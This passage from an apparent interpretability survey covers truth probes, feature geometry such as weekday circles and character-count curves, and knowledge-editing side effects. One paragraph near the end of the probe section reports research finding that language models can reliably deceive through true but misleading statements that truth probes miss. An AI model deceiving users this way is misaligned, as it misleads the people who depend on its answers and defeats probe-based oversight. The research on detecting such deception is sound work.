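Poulis and colleagues avoid this difficulty by labelling the statements the model reads. They also keep the subject fixed and make the task harder. The table gives the probability that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, where guessing would score 0.5.

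| Trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cities in a country, list of two | Same task, list of five | 0.57 |
| Counting cities in a country, list of five | Same task, list of five | 0.82 |
| Sums with one operation | Simple city statements | 0.96 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | below 0.65 |

The third row is encouraging because a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 could tell true statements about cities from false ones. But in the first row, the probe did little better than guessing even though training and testing involved the same kind of geographical knowledge. The model can check each city separately in a list of two but has to keep count in a list of five. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so length may account for part of the drop.

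The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Probes trained without the question sometimes failed when it was present. A description of a truth probe therefore needs to specify the model, layer and dataset, as Lee and colleagues ask, and also the prompt.

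### Before and after further training

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines how a truth direction develops during training in a one-layer toy network. Each training text contains two facts, either both correct or both random. The network first memorises the correct facts. Later it develops a direction that separates true from false, and uses it to lower its confidence in the second fact when the first is wrong. If language models acquire their truth directions in this way, the directions may partly represent how reliable the surrounding text is. That would fit another result cited by Poulis and colleagues, that a premise placed before a statement can change whether a probe classifies the statement as true.

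Developers often train a model further after someone has built a probe for it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested how this can affect a different direction, one that separates questions requiring reasoning from questions requiring factual recall. Nabi used 400 questions to compare a small Qwen3 model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In each version, a single direction separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, but the cosine between the two directions averaged only 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network.

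So the information was still present after training, but its direction had changed. Someone who refitted the probe would have seen no loss of accuracy and might have concluded that the direction was stable. The result comes from one model with 0.6 billion weights, and a classifier that used only the words in each question was right 96% of the time, so the direction may reflect vocabulary more than reasoning. A cosine of 0.45 also doesn't determine how often the old probe would be wrong. Still, the change in direction is enough reason to retest a truth probe after each round of training, without refitting it first.

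### What a truth probe can certify

A well-tested truth probe can show that the activations at a given layer of one version of a model distinguish true from false statements of the kinds it was tested on. This result is useful for short factual statements, whether affirmative or negated. It does not extend to statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic, or to subjects on which people can't supply reliable labels.

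A probe's accuracy also does not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend on the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe them. They argue that information counts as a belief only if it also guides what the model does. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that it does so for simple translations, but most of the transfer studies measured only how well probes distinguish true statements from false ones.

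Even a probe that read a model's beliefs perfectly would not detect every deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive by making misleading statements that are not false. For example, an estate agent asked about termites might truthfully answer that the kitchen is new, and a truth probe that works correctly would classify that answer as true.

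## Features that are not single directions: days of the week, board squares and counting

A linear probe can fail because researchers have labelled the wrong feature, even though the network represents a closely related one linearly. This happened with a network trained on the board game Othello. Days of the week and character counts are harder cases for the linear representation hypothesis, because language models arrange the days in a circle and the counts along a curve.

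### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without any description of the board. Non-linear probes could recover from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

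In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy, first layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black / white / empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black / white / empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
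| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The choice of labels matters because the players alternate. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so its colour depends on the combination of owner and turn. If the activation is a sum of one vector for the owner and another for the turn, no linear probe can score every black disc above every white one. A non-linear probe can, because it can combine owner and turn itself. The linear probe's 75% is about what it would score by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of each disc, since about half the squares are empty over a whole game.

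The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" vector for one square at every layer, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10. The 2022 study's more complicated method, based on its non-linear probe, had left an average of 0.12. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs with the "empty" vector, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

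However, the network does not rely only on the board to choose moves. In the second half of a game, it often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found similar board features in all of them. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one small network, though it still concerns a game with a fixed board and exact rules.

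### A circle of days

No change of labels turns the days of the week into a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several dimensions is more than a bundle of simpler ones. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

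- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this, because knowing one reveals little about the other.
- The parts are never active together. A separate direction for each breed of dog would be an example, if a dog can have only one breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values, however the axes are turned. Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is.

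Engels and colleagues searched for features that are not single directions, without choosing them in advance, by grouping sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2, three of the groups arranged days, months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. They ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility out of 1,000 groups. Most other high-ranking groups had no obvious meaning, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether features like these are rare or their method missed them.

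A circle suits calendar arithmetic because counting past Sunday returns to Monday. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and each day adds 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Saturday is then at about 257.1 degrees, and adding two days, or 102.9 degrees, gives 360, the same position as Monday. On a straight line from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), Saturday plus two would be 7, which doesn't correspond to any day.

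Engels and colleagues tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is":

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

In the other two models, the researchers changed the activation at the word for the day or month. They fitted a linear probe that maps the activation to a point on a circle, replaced that point with the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

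This is good evidence that the model can get the day the question starts from using the circle alone. It doesn't show that the day can be changed on its own, because the intervention also erased every other difference between prompts at that position.

### Adding six to August

Engels and colleagues concluded that the models use these circles to solve the problems. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers instead of rotating the calendar circle. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

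Feucht and colleagues found the part of the layer 18 activation that holds the result and copied it from calendar questions into ordinary sums. The model then output the total, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases, counting cases where it output 114 instead, and it never output a month. Even for questions that the model got wrong, 63% of the interventions revealed the correct total, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

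The two studies are compatible because the circle can identify the starting month without being the mechanism that adds to it. Feucht and colleagues also looked for a calendar circle for the answer at the end of the prompt, where the model does the addition. The answer had started to emerge there by layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25.

The addition still involves circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. A circle of period 10, for example, represents a number's last digit. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Changing them to correct the model's calendar calculations would probably also change its arithmetic.

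### Counting characters along a curve

Language models represent some quantities along a curve, even though a linear probe can read them almost perfectly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model must keep track of how many characters are in the current line, although it receives only tokens and not the visual layout of the page.

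After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting path through about six dimensions. In the three most prominent dimensions, the path resembled a spiral staircase.

A made-up staircase shows how both findings can be true. Let the activation for count *n* be

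(cos 10*n*°, sin 10*n*°, 0.01*n*)

The third number is the height, and a probe that reads only the height recovers *n*. But if noise shifts each number by about 0.05, the height is wrong by about five characters and the angle by only about 0.3 of a character. The angle alone doesn't determine *n*, because it repeats every 36 characters, but the height is accurate enough to show which turn of the staircase the point is on.

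The staircase also shows why editing along a probe's direction can fail even when the probe reads the count accurately. To change the count from 42 to 60, someone might add 0.18 along that direction. The new point has the right height for 60 but still has the angle for 42, which is on the opposite side of the staircase from 60. No count produces that activation, so later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

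Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, 150 well-separated points on a straight line would need very long vectors for the high counts, and transformers repeatedly rescale their activations. Second, the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. If each were a single number along a direction, their dot product would multiply them, and a product has no peak where the two are nearly equal. With curves, an attention head can rotate one against the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

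Interventions support this account. At the end of a line where "aluminum" would not fit, editing only the six-dimensional part of the activation changed whether the model started a new line. Removing that part from an early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. The character count therefore seems fairly well isolated from the model's other knowledge, even though it is not a single direction.

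The shape may not hold outside the range where researchers measured it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to the character counts in another model. The helix accounted for 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300.

### Straight and curved paths

Steering normally moves an activation in a straight line, so when a feature's activations lie on a curve, steering can push them off it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested what happens then in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. They gave it long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities it assigned to the next number closely matched that distribution, including its mean and spread. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread at 100, the activations traced a curve.

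The researchers then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to one of 500. Steering in a straight line towards the activation for 700 produced a mean of 500 but also made the spread much larger. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. A linear probe could identify the mean with up to 99% accuracy, yet steering along the difference between two probes' directions also distorted the distribution. The example is narrow, but it clearly shows that a quantity can be easy to read and still hard to change alone with a single direction.

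*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of path on four reasoning tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. It measured how far the model's output probabilities differed from those it produces without intervention.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
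| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer became Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. If the days lay on a perfect circle with a radius of 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, so it would be almost equally far from every day.

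A smooth curve can still suggest values that the model does not represent. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the weekday circle in the same model behaves like seven separate points. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day's point and changed quickly between points.

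Gupta and colleagues also looked for something the gaps between days could represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle recorded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a separate early-to-late direction changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not from one day to the other.

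The days of the week are seven separate values, so this may not apply to continuous quantities such as colour. But it does mean that a smooth curve drawn through a few averages is a hypothesis about what lies between them, and has to be tested separately.

### Curves in fragments

Sparse autoencoders describe activations with a list of separate directions, so they must use several to approximate a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In capture, the best outcome, a few directions span the whole curve and are active together at every point on it. In shattering, each direction covers a different stretch of the curve. In dilution, many directions overlap and no small group accounts for the curve.

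Five kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution, meaning that they needed many more dictionary entries to reconstruct a curve than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some entries that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

Together, the dictionary entries can still preserve the information in a curve. Gurnee and colleagues used ten entries to reconstruct the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku closely, with slight kinks. But each entry covers only a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and amplifying one alone moves the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disappointing results with dictionary features, such as unreliable steering. It might also explain why two training runs produce different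 dictionaries, since a curve can be divided in many ways. Bhalla and colleagues did not show how much of either problem comes from curves.

Entries that represent parts of the same concept can be grouped back together, but not reliably. Engels and colleagues grouped entries by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this method failed to separate colours, days and temperatures, and that grouping entries by when they were active together worked better. Their method also found an unexpected curve that tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

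### What would count against the hypothesis

Weekdays refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis only if "direction" means a single line. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane. Yao and colleagues, who treat the hypothesis as a family of claims, distinguish four versions, and the week gives different answers:

| Version | Applied to the days of the week | Holds? |
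|---|---|---|
| Displacement | One fixed vector always means "three days later" | No |
| Decoding | A weighted sum for each day detects that day | Yes |
| Subspace | The days lie in a flat space with few dimensions | Yes |
| Superposition | The activation is a sum of each feature's contribution | Possible, if a contribution can be a point in a plane |

Adding a fixed displacement to move three days ahead fails because the step from Monday to Thursday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Sunday. If the days lie on a perfect circle, adding the first step to Thursday gives a point almost three times as far from the centre as the days are, and the nearest day is still Thursday.

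Yao and colleagues argue that researchers often switch between versions without noticing. In one study, researchers found a direction for refusing requests and used it in two ways. They added the vector to activations, which depends on the vector's length, and they removed the activations' component along the vector, which depends only on the vector's line. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported them as evidence for a single direction, even though they support different claims.

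The Othello network represents the owner of each disc linearly, but not its colour. This shows why Lee and colleagues want each claim about linearity to name its feature, as well as its model, layer and dataset. Naming the model matters because developers keep replacing models, and evidence about one may not apply to the next. Much research doesn't make such specific claims. The longest list in Lee and colleagues' survey is of papers that assume linearity to justify a method.

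A feature that did not fit into any small flat space would be a more serious problem for the idea that models store facts as directions. Researchers have found something close to this in small recurrent networks, an older design, which stored the positions of symbols in nested layers like an onion. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet shown a pretrained large language model using such a non-linear representation. The circles and curves in this section don't clearly change that, because each lies within a flat space of a few dimensions.

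### Why not use a more powerful decoder?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a standard causal test becomes meaningless if researchers allow for non-linear features by using non-linear maps without any other restriction.

Causal abstraction is a test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first computes whether two inputs are equal and then uses the result. Researchers look for a reversible map that turns the network's activation into new coordinates, some of which represent whether the inputs are equal. They copy those coordinates from one run into another, convert back to an activation, and let the network continue. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, that is evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

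Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network counts as implementing any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs give different activations and that some activation produces each possible output. The map can then do the computing itself, much like a lookup table. It identifies the input from its unique activation, computes what the algorithm would do, and returns an activation that makes the network give the required output.

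Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The untrained models could not do this, yet they passed the test 100% of the time when the map was flexible enough. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map is therefore informative, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

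Requiring a probe to be linear is one way to keep it from computing features that the network itself does not represent, but researchers may then miss information stored in other forms. In the Othello study, researchers correctly concluded from the non-linear probe that the network tracked the board, but the probe's success did not show which features the network represented.

### From cycles and quantities to facts

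Researchers have found curves mainly where the values have a natural order, as days, ages and counts do. Most of the facts in the earlier cases link names that have no obvious order, such as countries and capitals. The weekday result is therefore little reason to expect that a model stores "the capital of France is Paris" along a curve.

The failure of a single linear map to decode companies' chief executives is not evidence that the model stores them along a curve. A non-linear decoder might succeed, but it could have learned the answers itself. To rule that out, the decoder would need to name the chief executives of companies absent from its training data, and fail when applied to a network with random weights.

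Curves are more likely to matter for facts whose answers are dates or amounts, such as the year of a battle. Replacing one year with another may not require knowing the curve, because a straight path and a curved path between two known points end in the same place. The curve matters for the values in between, and for whether a single "ten years later" vector works for every date. Dictionary features are also awkward for editing years, since amplifying an entry for the 1980s would leave the entries for the last digit unchanged.

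These are still predictions, because the experiments on days, months and counts changed values the model had taken or computed from its prompt, not facts stored in its weights.

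## Side effects of editing many facts

Correcting one fact often makes a model's other answers wrong. If a country gets a new prime minister, the model's answers to related questions, such as who is married to the prime minister, should also change, while most of its other answers about the country should stay the same. An edit can fail by leaving related facts unchanged or by altering unrelated ones. The damage to unrelated facts gets worse as edits accumulate, and after enough edits the model can lose its general abilities.

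### What should follow from one edit

Suppose that Dahl replaces Lund as prime minister of Norway (both names are invented), and someone edits a model to match.

| Question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Who is prime minister of the Kingdom of Norway? | Changes to Dahl |
| What office does Dahl hold? | Changes to prime minister of Norway |
| Who is married to Norway's prime minister? | Changes to Dahl's husband |
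| Who is prime minister of the country that contains Tromsø? | Changes to Dahl |
| What is the capital of Norway? | Stays Oslo |
| Who is prime minister of Sweden? | Stays the same |

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test called RippleEdits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It measures ripple effects, which are changes in a model's answers about other facts that follow from editing one fact. They took facts from the public database Wikidata and wrote rules for 54 relations to work out what each edit implies. The test has 2,000 edits that add recent facts, 1,000 false edits about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, all within two steps of the edited fact. They counted only edits that worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

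Across models, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. The table shows four of the six kinds of question for GPT-2 XL.

| Kind of question | Should the answer change? | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence (Dahl's office) | Yes | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| Fact about the new answer (Dahl's husband) | Yes | 17% | 38% | 35% |
| Edited fact reached through another subject (Tromsø) | Yes | 14% | 38% | 39% |
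| Other fact about the same subject (Oslo) | No | 34% | 38% | 39% |

The last row shows that the edits also damaged facts that should not have changed. The model answered every question in that row correctly before the edits, but got more than 60% of them wrong afterward. Tests that check only similar subjects, such as Sweden, would miss this damage.

The models did much better when a question used another name for the subject, answering at least 86.8% correctly in every setting. Yan and colleagues found a lower rate with a stricter test, while Cohen and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the new answer within 20 tokens.

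Some consequences are missing because, as with the Eiffel Tower, a ROME edit has no effect on prompts that don't mention the edited subject, such as "What office does Dahl hold?" But many edits change the model's answers about related facts without correcting them. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to a LLaMA model, the model gave the old answer in about 20% of cases. In 45% it gave no answer, such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

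The consequences of an edit were also harder to get right for popular subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 54% on logical consequences for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular subject.

### Storing thousands of facts at once

ROME writes one fact into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for writing thousands of facts at once and spreading them over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J).

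For each fact, MEMIT searches for a change to the activation at the subject's last token in layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. It then edits layers 3 through 8 in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so each layer contributes about a sixth. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step because editing one layer changes the inputs to the next.

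Within a layer, the update to the weight matrix is

Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C*₀ + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of *K* are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of *R* are the changes needed in the layer's outputs. *C*₀ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, scaled by a number that sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT have the same goal, except that ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly, while MEMIT allows it to be stored approximately.

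For example, suppose one new fact has a key with a squared length of 8, and *C*₀ is 2 times the identity matrix. The layer then makes 8/(2 + 8) = 80% of the requested change. Another subject whose key has a dot product of 2 with the first key receives 2/10 = 20% of the requested change. Increasing *C*₀ reduces the effect on the other subject but also weakens the edit.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once. The model then answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME inserted the same facts one after another, the model answered 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones correctly. So GPT-J's weights could hold 10,000 new facts, but ROME's repeated edits damaged the model.

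### Keeping edits away from preserved facts

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the compromise by making the update respond only to directions that the keys of preserved facts don't use. If *K*₀ contains the preserved keys, a projection matrix *P* removes every part of an update Δ that would respond to them, so Δ*PK*₀ = 0. The layer's outputs for those keys then stay the same however large the update is.

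Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the preserved facts use only the first two. A new fact has the key (2, 1, 0.5), and its output needs to change by *r*. AlphaEdit can use only the third neuron, so, ignoring the terms that limit the update's size, it adds *r* times the row (0, 0, 2). The new fact's output changes by 0.5 × 2 = 1 times *r*, and the output for a preserved fact with the key (3, 1, 0) doesn't change.

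In practice, no direction is completely unused. AlphaEdit estimates *K*₀ from 100,000 samples based on Wikipedia and treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. If the preserved fact's key were really (3, 1, 0.05), that fact would receive 10% of the change. If the third entry of the new fact's key were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the update would have to be five times as large, and the preserved fact would receive half of the change.

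Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. They used CounterFact with its original, lenient scoring.

| | Edited facts | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, but its score for similar subjects still fell by more than 21 points. The proof holds only for the preserved keys that AlphaEdit sampled, and only to the extent that the "unused" directions really are unused. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same figures on this model, including 69.0% for similar subjects.

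### How many edits a model can take

The number of edits a model can withstand depends on the editing method and how many facts it stores at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. With both methods, the model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse. The model also lost earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

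Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit remained stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Heavy editing also made models worse at general tasks and at deciding which requests to refuse. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits. They edited one fact at a time, which is harder than editing in batches and may explain much of the difference.

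Edits made from longer pieces of text damage a model sooner than edits of single facts. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested free-text edits on Qwen2.5 7B. Two earlier methods, AnyEdit and RECT, reduced the model's accuracy on three language tasks to nearly zero within 100 edits.

The usual tests can miss such a collapse. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and method. In three of the five, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to the level of guessing. The model still gave the new answers every time, and the usual check on unrelated facts showed no problem.

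### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

If side effects come from overlapping representations, researchers should be able to predict them before editing. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposed that these overlaps are the main source of side effects. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measure of entanglement called CLaRE. Two facts are entangled if their representations overlap so much that changing one changes the other.

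CLaRE runs the unedited model on a prompt for each fact, such as "The capital of Denmark is", and records the activation at the subject's last token. It uses the last layer that causal tracing links to factual recall, which is about a third of the way through the network. The entanglement score for two facts is the cosine of the angle between their activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

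Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from three existing datasets. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, with one fact to edit and one to leave alone as a control. They edited the first fact with five methods: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and two methods that restrict the size of an update, RECT and PRUNE. They measured the side effect on the control fact by how far the model's scores for all possible next words moved and by how much the log-probability of the original answer changed.

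For comparison, they used GradSim, a measure from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024). It compares the two facts' gradients, which describe how changing each weight would affect each answer. The table gives the range of rank correlations with the side effects across all five methods and both measurements.

| Model | CLaRE | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.53 to 0.56 |
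| GPT-J | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.31 to 0.47 |

CLaRE also needs much less storage, because it keeps a few thousand numbers per fact, while GradSim keeps one for every weight in the model. This made it possible to compare every pair of facts in the collection. Side effects were small for scores below about 0.7 and rose sharply above that. In GPT-J, the fact with the most scores above 0.7 was Kate Winslet's citizenship, which was entangled with 1,257 other facts. In one group of 1,149 entangled facts, 88% of the links connected facts about different subjects. An editor who protected only other facts about Winslet would therefore miss most of the facts at risk.

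### What the correlation says about cause

Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They measured the overlap before the edit, so the edit can't have caused it. A causal link is also plausible, since the formulas for ROME and MEMIT imply that an edit carries over to other subjects with similar keys. However, CLaRE measures the similarity of keys only indirectly, by comparing activations in the residual stream.

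Similarity between the prompts could produce both the overlap and the side effects. "The capital of Denmark is" and "The capital of Sweden is" share their wording and concern similar subjects. The word "capital" comes before the country's name, so the activation at the name reflects the question as well as the country. A causal test would make two facts' activations less similar, keep everything else the same, and check whether the side effect shrinks. Baser and colleagues did not do this. Comparing the five methods is a weak substitute, since they all change MLP weights in similar ways.

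The pairs were chosen to cover a wide range of side effects, which tends to raise a correlation above what random pairs would give. In a separate analysis comparing layers, the correlations for Llama 3 were 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results for the same kind of side effect.

A high entanglement score doesn't guarantee a side effect. Changing Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL shifted the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88. Another example reported as a minimal effect is less convincing. Changing Germany's official language to English in Llama 3 shifted the log-probability of Polish for Poland by 1.43, about a fourfold change in probability if the logarithm is natural.

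CLaRE also doesn't measure whether a change is desirable. A large shift in the answer about the prime minister's husband could be a correct consequence of the edit or an error, and both would count as side effects of the same size. The score is most useful for deciding which facts to check after an edit.

### Small changes in weak directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation for why small edits can cause widespread damage. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts an activation slightly along a direction with little variation, that shift can be far larger than any the model normally produces there.

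They collect *n* activations from one layer and find their principal directions, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The typical size of an activation along direction *k* is σ*ₖ*/√*n*, where σ*ₖ* is a singular value, a measure of the total variation in that direction. If an edit moves an activation by *cₖ* along it, the relative change is

*Rₖ* = √*n* |*cₖ*| / σ*ₖ*

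An edit causes more distortion along directions where activations are usually small. Suppose activations are typically about 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another. An edit that moves an activation by 0.1 along both changes it by 1% in the first direction and 1,000% in the second. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was about 40 million times the smallest. If 1,000 edits push the same way, they could cause 1,000 times the distortion of one edit. This estimate is only rough, because the directions with small activations also shift as edits accumulate.

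Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often changed many directions by more than their normal size. But a large relative change does harm only if later layers use the direction, and the researchers don't assume that weak directions carry anything meaningful. They call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and the evidence connecting it to behaviour is mixed. For ROME, larger relative changes were associated with worse answers about unrelated facts (correlation −0.91), but for AlphaEdit the correlation was close to zero. Even the ROME correlation could arise simply because the changes and the damage both grow with the number of edits.

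Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute the damage to disrupted strong directions instead. They studied the singular directions of the weight matrices, not of the activations, and found that repeated edits disrupted the dominant ones as the model's abilities declined. Protecting these directions helped preserve general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Both accounts could be partly right, but this result makes it unlikely that weak directions explain all of the damage.

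### Whether a small update can follow logic

A sufficiently careful update might avoid damaging unrelated facts. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) ask whether any small update can reliably carry a change in a fact over to its logical consequences. For a small enough change Δθ in the weights, a statement's score changes by approximately the dot product of Δθ and the statement's gradient. Whether two statements' scores change together therefore depends on how their gradients are related.

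In Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, Chang and colleagues measured a cosine of about +0.85 between the gradients for facts and those for their negations, so a typical update that makes "Dahl is prime minister" more likely would also make "Dahl is not prime minister" more likely. The cosine would be −1 if every such update made the negation less likely by the same amount. However, they measured gradients only for the last layer and the output weights, while ROME and MEMIT edit earlier layers.

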